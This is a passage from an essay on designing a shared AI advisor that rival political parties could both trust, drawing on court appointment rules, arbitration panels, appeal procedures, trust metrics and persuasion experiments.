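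German polls have long placed the court among the country's most trusted institutions. Its appointment rules may have helped, but Germany's party system and political history differ from America's in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. The two-thirds rule protects only the parties whose votes are needed. The far-right AfD, the second-largest party in the lower house since 2025, has been left out of the bargaining.

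Reaching broad agreement can also be slow. In July 2025 the lower house called off a vote on three new judges after many Christian Democrats refused to support Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor whom the Social Democrats had nominated. She withdrew in August, and the house elected three judges in September. The court kept working because German law keeps judges in their posts until their successors are appointed. Factions that need to agree on reviewers for an AI advisor could adopt the same rule.

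### Panels that the parties choose

In much commercial and international arbitration, each side names one member of a three-person panel, and those two agree on a chair. Each side then has a panelist who understands its case and can object if the others ignore it.

Arbitrators appointed by one side tend to favour that side. In 2010 the Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg found dissents in 34 of 150 decisions in disputes between investors and governments, nearly all by the arbitrator the losing side had appointed. This doesn't prove bias, since parties choose people who already share their view of the law. But Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev later gave arbitration professionals an imaginary case, varying only who had appointed them, and those appointed by a party still tended to favour it.

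A partisan reviewer is most persuasive to their own side when they endorse a judgment against it. Suppose the left thinks a judgment against it has a 50% chance of being sound, and its own reviewer would sign a sound one 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. The left should raise its estimate to 80% if the reviewer signs and lower it to 20% if the reviewer dissents. But a reviewer who dissents from every adverse judgment gives the left no information about whether a judgment is sound.

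Without a neutral chair, such a panel can easily deadlock, which usually helps the accused. The evenly split US Federal Election Commission often deadlocks. A 2017 report by Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, found that the share of important enforcement votes ending in deadlock had risen from about 3% in 2006 to about 30% in 2016.

Two factions should therefore decide beforehand what happens when their reviewers can't agree. If a tie blocks publication, the side that expects to lose can stop the judgment by having its reviewer disagree. It is safer to publish the advisor's judgment anyway, with both reviewers' objections beside it. The reviewers' job is to check whether the advisor followed the agreed procedure. Like the operator's board, they shouldn't vote on the advisor's answer.

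### AI arbitrators and losers' consent

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes. According to Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, it covers cases begun after 3 November 2025 that the arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties have to opt in. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards.

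AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties submit their documents, check the AI's summaries of them, then review or correct its analysis of the case. The AI drafts an award, but a human arbitrator evaluates the case, can revise the draft and issues the final decision. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls the system "a supervised workflow" and says it is not a robot judge.

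Little is known about how the AI arbitrator has performed. The AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% sooner. But the only clear sign that it has been used is a mention of a first official case in Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (March 2026), a partly AI-written notice. So the savings may be projections, and there is no public evidence on whether losers accept its awards as readily as human arbitrators' awards.

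Letting the parties correct the AI's summary of their case before it reaches a conclusion is a good precedent. Having a human sign the judgment is harder to copy, because rival factions would argue about who should sign. If the signer could change the judgment, the factions would also have to trust that person's politics.

Surveys suggest that people want a human involved. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans about a landlord-tenant dispute in which an AI proposed a solution without a human judge. Respondents worried most often about errors, followed by the lack of a human element. Even so, they leaned slightly towards thinking the benefits outweighed the risks, averaging 3.28 on a five-point scale.

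People who thought AI recommendations were fair were more positive about AI mediation, but left–right position made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging, although the dispute was about rent, which doesn't set one party's voters against another's.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and then told every participant that each decision had gone against them. Beforehand, about half had talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a map of other participants' predicted positions and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences.

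| Outcome | Effect of seeing the map, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | 0.77 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 |
| Change in support for the policy | 0.10 |

The effect on willingness to abide by the decisions was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), and the map didn't measurably change people's opinions of the policies. Trust in a decision therefore rose without agreement about the policy, which is close to what a shared advisor needs. The decisions were simulated and nothing was at stake, so real partisans might be less generous.

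The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but didn't significantly raise their trust. Among people who had done the interview, the map's effect on trust was only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so were more resentful when they lost. If that is right, asking a party for a long submission and then giving it a one-line answer could be worse than not asking.

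The experiment also shows how easily a misleading display can create trust. The researchers chose which participants appeared on the map so that the crowd seemed to support the announced result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. Each faction should be able to check that any summary of opinion or evidence includes everything it claims to cover.

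### A form for the judgment

The evidence suggests a standard form for written judgments. Each judgment should quote the agreed question, so that nobody can change it afterwards, and state each side's case in words that side has corrected. It should then give the evidence, a probability, and the findings that would change that probability, and end with any dissent and the deadline for appeals.

Here is an invented judgment that goes against the left:

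| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | The state will raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 on 1 January 2027. From the last quarter of 2026 to the last quarter of 2028, will restaurant employment in its border counties grow by at least 2 percentage points less than in the adjoining counties of the next state? The first official payroll count published in 2029 will settle this. |
| The left's case | Better pay means that fewer workers quit and that local people have more to spend, so any gap will be small. |
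| The right's case | Restaurants have thin profit margins, and new ones will open across the border instead. |
| Evidence | The gap reached 2 points after 7 of 12 earlier increases of similar size. This increase affects more restaurant workers than most of those did. The left's point about workers quitting has good support, but it was also true of the earlier increases. |
| Judgment | 65% yes. The best estimate of the gap is 2.8 points, with an 80% chance that it will be between 0.1 and 5.5. Whether the increase is worthwhile is for voters and legislators to decide. |
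| What would change it | About 50% if a wage survey shows that fewer than a fifth of these workers earn under $15. About 75% if restaurants near the border have already cut hiring. |
| Dissent | The left's reviewer says 45%. Three of the 12 increases came during a recession, and the gap reached 2 points in all three. Without them the count is 4 of 9. The other two reviewers would keep them, because the adjoining counties were in the same recession. |
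| Appeal | Either party may appeal within 10 days. The panel will rule within 20 days after that. |

The left has lost, but it can see that the advisor considered its argument, and it can quote the 35% chance that the gap will stay below 2 points. The right can quote the 65% chance that it won't. Neither side can honestly claim that the advisor has settled whether to raise the wage.

Dissents could turn into campaign material, so each dissenter should have to give a probability. If the answer is yes, the advisor's Brier score on this question will be 0.12 and the dissenter's 0.30, where lower is better. If it is no, the scores will be 0.42 and 0.20. After a few dozen judgments, both parties could see whether the left's reviewer usually notices real mistakes or just objects whenever the left loses.

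### Appeals

A party should be able to appeal if the operator broke the agreement (for example, by using the wrong model version), if the judgment contains a factual error, or if important new evidence has appeared, but not just because it dislikes the answer. The panel can order the operator to correct the fault and run the same model again, but it can't choose a new probability itself.

Repeated runs could let a party cheat, because a model's answers vary slightly by chance. If they vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a party that could order five new runs and keep the best would gain nearly 5 points on average from luck alone. The operator should average the same number of runs as before, and the parties should agree in advance on how much the result must change before it replaces the original figure.

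The losing side also shouldn't be able to delay a judgment until after a vote by appealing. The judgment should stay public during an appeal, with a note that a party has challenged it. To discourage weak appeals, the factions could borrow a rule from tennis, where players had a limited number of challenges under electronic review and lost one only when they were wrong. Three unsuccessful appeals a year might be enough for each party. New evidence that appears after the deadline can go into a new judgment, with the old one left on the record.

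### What courts have that an advisor lacks

A party that loses in court usually has to comply whether or not it thinks the procedure was fair. Although Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", governments generally enforce its rulings. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to carry out a court order to desegregate a school. Arbitrators can't enforce their own awards either, but national courts in more than 170 countries will enforce most international awards under a 1958 treaty.

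Nobody can force a party to believe a forecast. Its leaders can call the advisor biased, commission their own estimate and carry on, risking embarrassment at worst. People obey courts partly because courts can enforce their orders, so the evidence from courts probably overstates how well a good procedure would work for an advisor.

The nearest substitute is a rule of the legislature that requires some response to the judgment, such as a hearing. A majority can usually change or waive such a rule, so it restrains the party in power only if breaking it would hurt that party politically.

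Compliance would also achieve less for an AI advisor than for a court. A court has done its job if the losing litigant pays damages, even if the litigant still thinks the judge was wrong. But a political party gains nothing from the advisor's forecast if it attends the required hearing and then ignores the forecast when it writes the bill.

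## Testing whether both factions trust the advisor with good reason

To find out whether each party really relies on the advisor or only goes through the motions, the factions need a definition of success that they could fail to meet. "Both parties value the advisor's work" isn't one, because nobody could ever show it to be false. A usable definition might say that, after a year in which at least 12 judgments went against each side:

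- at least 60% of each party's legislators still consult the advisor when they don't have to
- each party follows it much more often when it is right than when it is wrong
- each party can guess, to within 10 percentage points, how many of its opponents consult it

The parties can haggle over the numbers, but they have to fix them before the first judgment.

### Five measures of trust

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
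|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ask people | An answer costs nothing, so people can give the one their party expects |
| Belief change | Ask for a probability before and after the advisor's answer | A wrong answer can change beliefs too |
| Willingness to bet or be bound | Offer a bet on the advisor's accuracy, or ask a party to sign before it sees the answer | A party may sign only because it expects to win |
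| Citation by both parties | Count mentions in speeches and reports | Parties quote the judgments they like |
| Continued use after an adverse judgment | Record who consults the advisor next time | Some may have no other source |

Asking people how much they trust an advisor is the easiest test to run and the least informative. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to. They found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty of those used novices, so there is little evidence about people as experienced as party staff.

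Belief change has a different weakness, which is that an advisor can change people's beliefs even when it is wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that the researchers had made left-leaning or right-leaning. In the first of the two experiments, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when the chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.96 points when the chatbot wrongly called it false. On false headlines, wrong verdicts had a weaker effect than correct ones, moving trust by 0.45 points compared with 0.78.

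A bet is a better test of trust. A legislator's aide could choose either the advisor or an economist from the aide's own party to answer a factual question, and win $50 if the answer is correct. An aide who thinks the advisor is biased has a financial reason to choose the economist. Citations of the advisor's judgments are also useful evidence if the factions count only the times a party cites a judgment that goes against it.

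Continued voluntary use after an unfavorable judgment is probably the best single measure. The factions should compare it with use after favorable judgments. If the left consults the advisor on 70% of optional questions after a win but only 40% after a loss, it has been using the advisor mainly to hear judgments it likes.

### The less trusting side

Suppose 90% of the left and 30% of the right keep using one advisor after it judges against them, while 55% of the left and 50% of the right keep using another. The first has the higher average, 60% against 52.5%, but it doesn't work as a shared advisor because most of the right has stopped using it. Joint trust needs both sides, so evaluators should report the lower percentage for each advisor, here 30% and 50%. An operator could raise the average by pleasing only the side that was already happy.

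Using the lower of the two sides' scores also has drawbacks. A party could feign distrust to win concessions, which is a reason to measure what its staff do rather than what they say. Random error also makes the lower score slightly too low on average. If both sides' true figure is 50% and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the lower estimate will average about 48%.

Each side also has to know that the other relies on the advisor, and partisans can be poor judges of each other. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans for their views on buying environmentally friendly products, then for their guesses about the other side's views. Democrats underestimated Republican support by about 1.5 standard deviations, while Republicans were off by about 0.2.

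The same method works for an advisor. The operator asks members of each party whether they would use the advisor for the next question, has them guess what percentage of the other party would, and pays for accurate guesses. If 60% of the right would use it but the left guesses 30%, the left may refuse a deal that it would accept if it knew the real figure. Publishing that figure might fix the problem, but it won't help if the left's guess of 30% is correct.

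### High trust and deserved trust

Two factions consult the same advisor on yes/no questions whose answers later become known. The advisor is right 75% of the time. Faction A follows its advice in 80% of the cases where it is right and 70% of those where it is wrong. Faction B follows it in 60% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong.

| | Faction A | Faction B |
|---|---|---|
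| Follows the advisor when it is right | 80% | 60% |
| Follows the advisor when it is wrong | 70% | 20% |
| Difference | 10 points | 40 points |
| Share of the advice it follows that is right | 77% | 90% |
| Share of all questions it ends up getting right | 67.5% | 65% |

Faction A trusts the advisor more, but Faction B is much better at telling good advice from bad. The advice A follows is right 77% of the time, barely better than the 75% A would get by following all of it.

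The bottom row shows that B gets slightly fewer questions right than A, even though it discriminates better, because it rejects so much good advice. Both factions would do better by always following the advisor, which is right 75% of the time. If neither faction changed its habits, B would outscore A only if the advisor's accuracy fell below about 71%. For example, if an update cut the advisor's accuracy to 60%, A would get 60% of questions right and B 68%.

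A single score for good decisions therefore mixes up two things, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate using signal detection theory. One is how willing people are to follow advice, and the other is how well they distinguish right advice from wrong. The usual measure of the second is

d′ = z(follows when right) − z(follows when wrong)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A scores 0.84 − 0.52, or 0.32, and B scores 0.25 + 0.84, or 1.09. Zero would mean no ability to discriminate at all.

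In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people shown a richer display of the AI's advice followed correct advice 77% of the time instead of 68%, but they also followed incorrect advice 65% of the time instead of 56%. Their decisions improved overall only because the AI was right in 75% of cases. A richer display could also raise both factions' trust in an advisor without making either faction better at spotting bad advice.

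To use these measures in politics, the factions need to record each person's answer before the advisor gives its own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts people by whether they change a wrong answer after good advice and keep a right one after bad advice. Without a record of the first answer, someone who already agreed with the advisor looks the same as someone who changed their answer to follow its advice.

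The factions should also score welcome and adverse judgments separately. B's 60% could come from accepting 95% of the correct judgments that suited it and 25% of those that hurt it, in which case B isn't discerning at all. Wrong answers take longest to collect, because an advisor that is right 90% of the time has to give 400 answers to produce 40 wrong ones. Even then, the margin of error on B's 20% is about 12 points. None of this works for judgments about a bill's effects, because nobody ever learns who was right.

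### Deferring too much

Real people often behave like faction A. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* covers three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, in which researchers secretly instructed an AI assistant to give wrong answers to some reasoning puzzles. People working alone got about 46% of the puzzles right, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. People with access to the AI got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. In the first study, those who consulted it followed correct advice over 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time.

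Having something at stake helps people avoid relying on bad advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to a mostly wrong AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. When researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. Party staff have careers at stake, but those careers may depend more on agreeing with the leader than on being accurate.

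Berger and colleagues propose having a person answer without seeing the AI's answer. If the two disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. Across ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting fake videos, this method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. People shown correct AI advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was correct.

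The method did worse in the minority of cases where the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake. Two members of one party are especially likely to share mistakes about politics. A party using this method could choose a tiebreaker from outside the party.

### What people make of a political message from an AI

Several experiments have tested whether people treat a political message differently when they think an AI wrote it. In Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), *Receptive to AI*, about 2,100 people in four studies read messages that opposed their own opinions. Everyone in a study read the same text, but the researchers varied who had supposedly written it.

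| Topic | People | AI source | Human source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | 457 | ChatGPT | Another participant |
| Universal healthcare | 449 | ChatGPT | An expert |
| Vaccination | 529 | Bard | A social media influencer |
| Gun control | 665 | PaLM 2 | An advocacy group |

People thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them, even compared with an expert. In the last two studies they were also more open to the opposing message. Those who thought the gun control message came from an AI felt slightly warmer towards the other side, rating it 40.5 on a feeling thermometer, compared with 36.0 among the others.

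Openness is easier to produce than a changed mind, and Lu and colleagues report only preliminary evidence of changed minds. An influencer and an advocacy group are also easy sources to outperform. The effect doesn't depend on the message being true. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) quotes Tormala as saying the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate".

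Warnings of partisan bias make an AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them truthfully. Before the discussion, a quarter of them saw no warning, a quarter read a general warning that AI can be biased, and the rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

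Half of those who read the partisan warning also saw evidence about Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned of his $1 million gift to President Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump. All of this evidence was true, so an opponent of a shared advisor may not need to lie to make each party suspect that it favors the other.

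| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Partisan bias | 0.93 |
| Partisan bias, plus the evidence about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning cut the chatbot's effect by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. The general warning made almost no difference. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more, argued more, and were less willing to repeat the exercise. Democrats and Republicans didn't differ significantly.

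Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, which is encouraging for a shared advisor. But the experiment used one short conversation with a single model that is now outdated, and participants came from an online panel. Because the model always argued for the economists' consensus, the experiment can't show whether the warning made people more discerning, like faction B, or just harder to persuade.

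The Stanford result and the warning result are compatible if people are open to an AI because they assume it has no side. Many people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. A warning replaces that assumption with suspicion and makes people somewhat less open to the AI.

Two other experiments partly support this explanation. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 percentage points among those who knew it was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI also saw it as less neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the gap. So whether an AI label helps or hurts seems to depend on whether people associate it with neutrality.

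In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,601 Americans and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between those labeled "expert AI", those labeled "policy expert" and those with no label. They deliberately chose policies that few people feel strongly about, such as paying college athletes, so perceived neutrality may have mattered less. The experiments also differ in topics, dates and human sources, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

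If the explanation is right, a new advisor may start with some goodwill from both parties and lose part of it as soon as a party leader attacks it. Audits, joint tests and a public record are meant to give people a better reason to believe the advisor is neutral than a vague impression that machines are. It is unknown whether they would also limit the loss of trust after an attack, because none of these experiments included them.

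### Early signs of failure

A faction that is about to leave after a loss will probably cut its voluntary use of the advisor first. It may also file more appeals, ask to renegotiate the terms or try to cut the operator's budget. A fall in use after each adverse judgment is a warning, though a single month of low use is weak evidence.

Leaders may attack the advisor in public and still use it in private. The operator can detect this by comparing each party's speeches with its number of queries, and it should publish the totals without revealing the questions. Secret use may improve a party's decisions, but it doesn't build joint trust, because the other side sees only the attacks. Leaders who attack an advisor also have a reason to hide their use of it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning reduced support for politicians using AI to gather policy information by about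 a quarter of a standard deviation.

An operator that tracks only how far people's beliefs move could mistake persuasion for trust. A sign of this mistake is that beliefs move as much after wrong answers as after right ones, or that people change their minds but don't use the advisor again.

When both factions defer too much to the advisor, everything looks fine. Appeals stop, reviewers no longer dissent, and staff stop writing down their own answers before seeing the advisor's. The factions could check for this with a method from airport security, where software projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. With both factions' prior consent, the operator would occasionally give staff a judgment containing a deliberate error, and reveal the error before anyone could act on the judgment. If staff in both factions catch 15 errors out of 20 one year and 6 out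 of 20 the next, they are probably deferring too much, which an opinion poll would not detect.

A shared error is even harder to notice, because nobody knows where to test for it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that if most people rely on AI trained on overlapping data, their ways of gathering and judging evidence may converge, and they may lose the skill to check the results. The early signs are that the parties lay off their economists, the budget office stops making its own estimate, and newspapers quote only the advisor.

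### One advisor or several

Those dangers are the main argument for having several competing advisors. One advisor can expose another's errors, and no single company or government can corrupt or switch off all of them. Competition also gives each developer a reason to look for the others' mistakes.

One objection to a shared advisor is that people would choose one that agrees with them. When He and colleagues let 293 people pick a fact-checking chatbot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But in their other experiment, where everyone had to use both, people changed their minds nearly as much after talking to the opposing side's chatbot as after talking to their own side's. A shared advisor could therefore teach people things they would not hear from a source they chose themselves.

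Rival advisors are also less of a safeguard if they make the same errors as the shared advisor. Kota found a 77% overlap between two models' errors. With that much overlap, a rival would disagree with the shared advisor on only two or three of every ten yes/no questions that the shared advisor got wrong. A rival that was 90% accurate and erred independently would disagree on about nine.

The factions can get most of the benefits of both arrangements by keeping one shared advisor for the judgments that trigger a hearing and paying at least two rival systems to answer the same questions. The rival systems would submit their answers before seeing the shared advisor's, and the operator would publish all the answers together. A disagreement would prompt a review but wouldn't let either party substitute the answer it preferred. The parties should also keep some human economists to check the sources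 that all the systems share.

### A trial with real partisans

None of the experiments above followed politically active people through months of use and a series of losses. A better trial could work like this:

1. Researchers nominated by both parties recruit 1,600 local party officials and activists, 800 from each side.
2. For six months, they all use the same advisor on 40 difficult questions about facts and short-term forecasts. They give their own answer, see the advisor's, then give a final answer, and earn money for accuracy.
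3. The researchers assign three safeguards at random and independently of each other. Half the participants get an audit report from examiners their own party chose, half see the advisor's forecasting record, and half can correct its account of their side's case and appeal.
4. The advisor answers a large bank of questions in advance. The researchers then pick equal numbers of judgments that hurt each side, without altering any. A lottery decides whether each person's first political judgment is welcome or adverse.
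5. Halfway through, a random half of the participants read real criticism of the advisor by a prominent member of their own party.
6. After each judgment, participants choose whether the advisor or an economist from their own side will decide a bonus on the next question. At the end, they guess how many of their opponents chose the advisor.

If the advisor is right on 30 of the 40 questions, each participant sees ten wrong answers, which is enough to calculate how well each party tells right answers from wrong ones. If 400 people in a party receive a given safeguard and 400 don't, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect on continued use within that party. Whether a safeguard protects the advisor against attack is harder to measure, because even with both parties combined, the trial could reliably detect only a reduction in damage of about 14 points or more.

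If the tests show that the forecasting record keeps people using the advisor after a loss and the audit doesn't, the factions might spend less on audits, though they would still need some to catch tampering. If a safeguard makes people follow right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, it raises trust without helping them tell the two apart, and the factions shouldn't count it as a success.

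There are too few legislators for a trial of this size, but a legislature could randomise bills instead of people. The advisor would issue a judgment on each of 60 bills, and a random half would get the full procedure, with corrected summaries, dissents and appeals. Researchers would count how often the losing party quoted the judgment or answered it in debate. With 30 bills in each group, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 36 percentage points or more.

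People who volunteer for either trial are probably more open to an AI advisor than colleagues who refuse, so a failure among volunteers would be more informative than a success.
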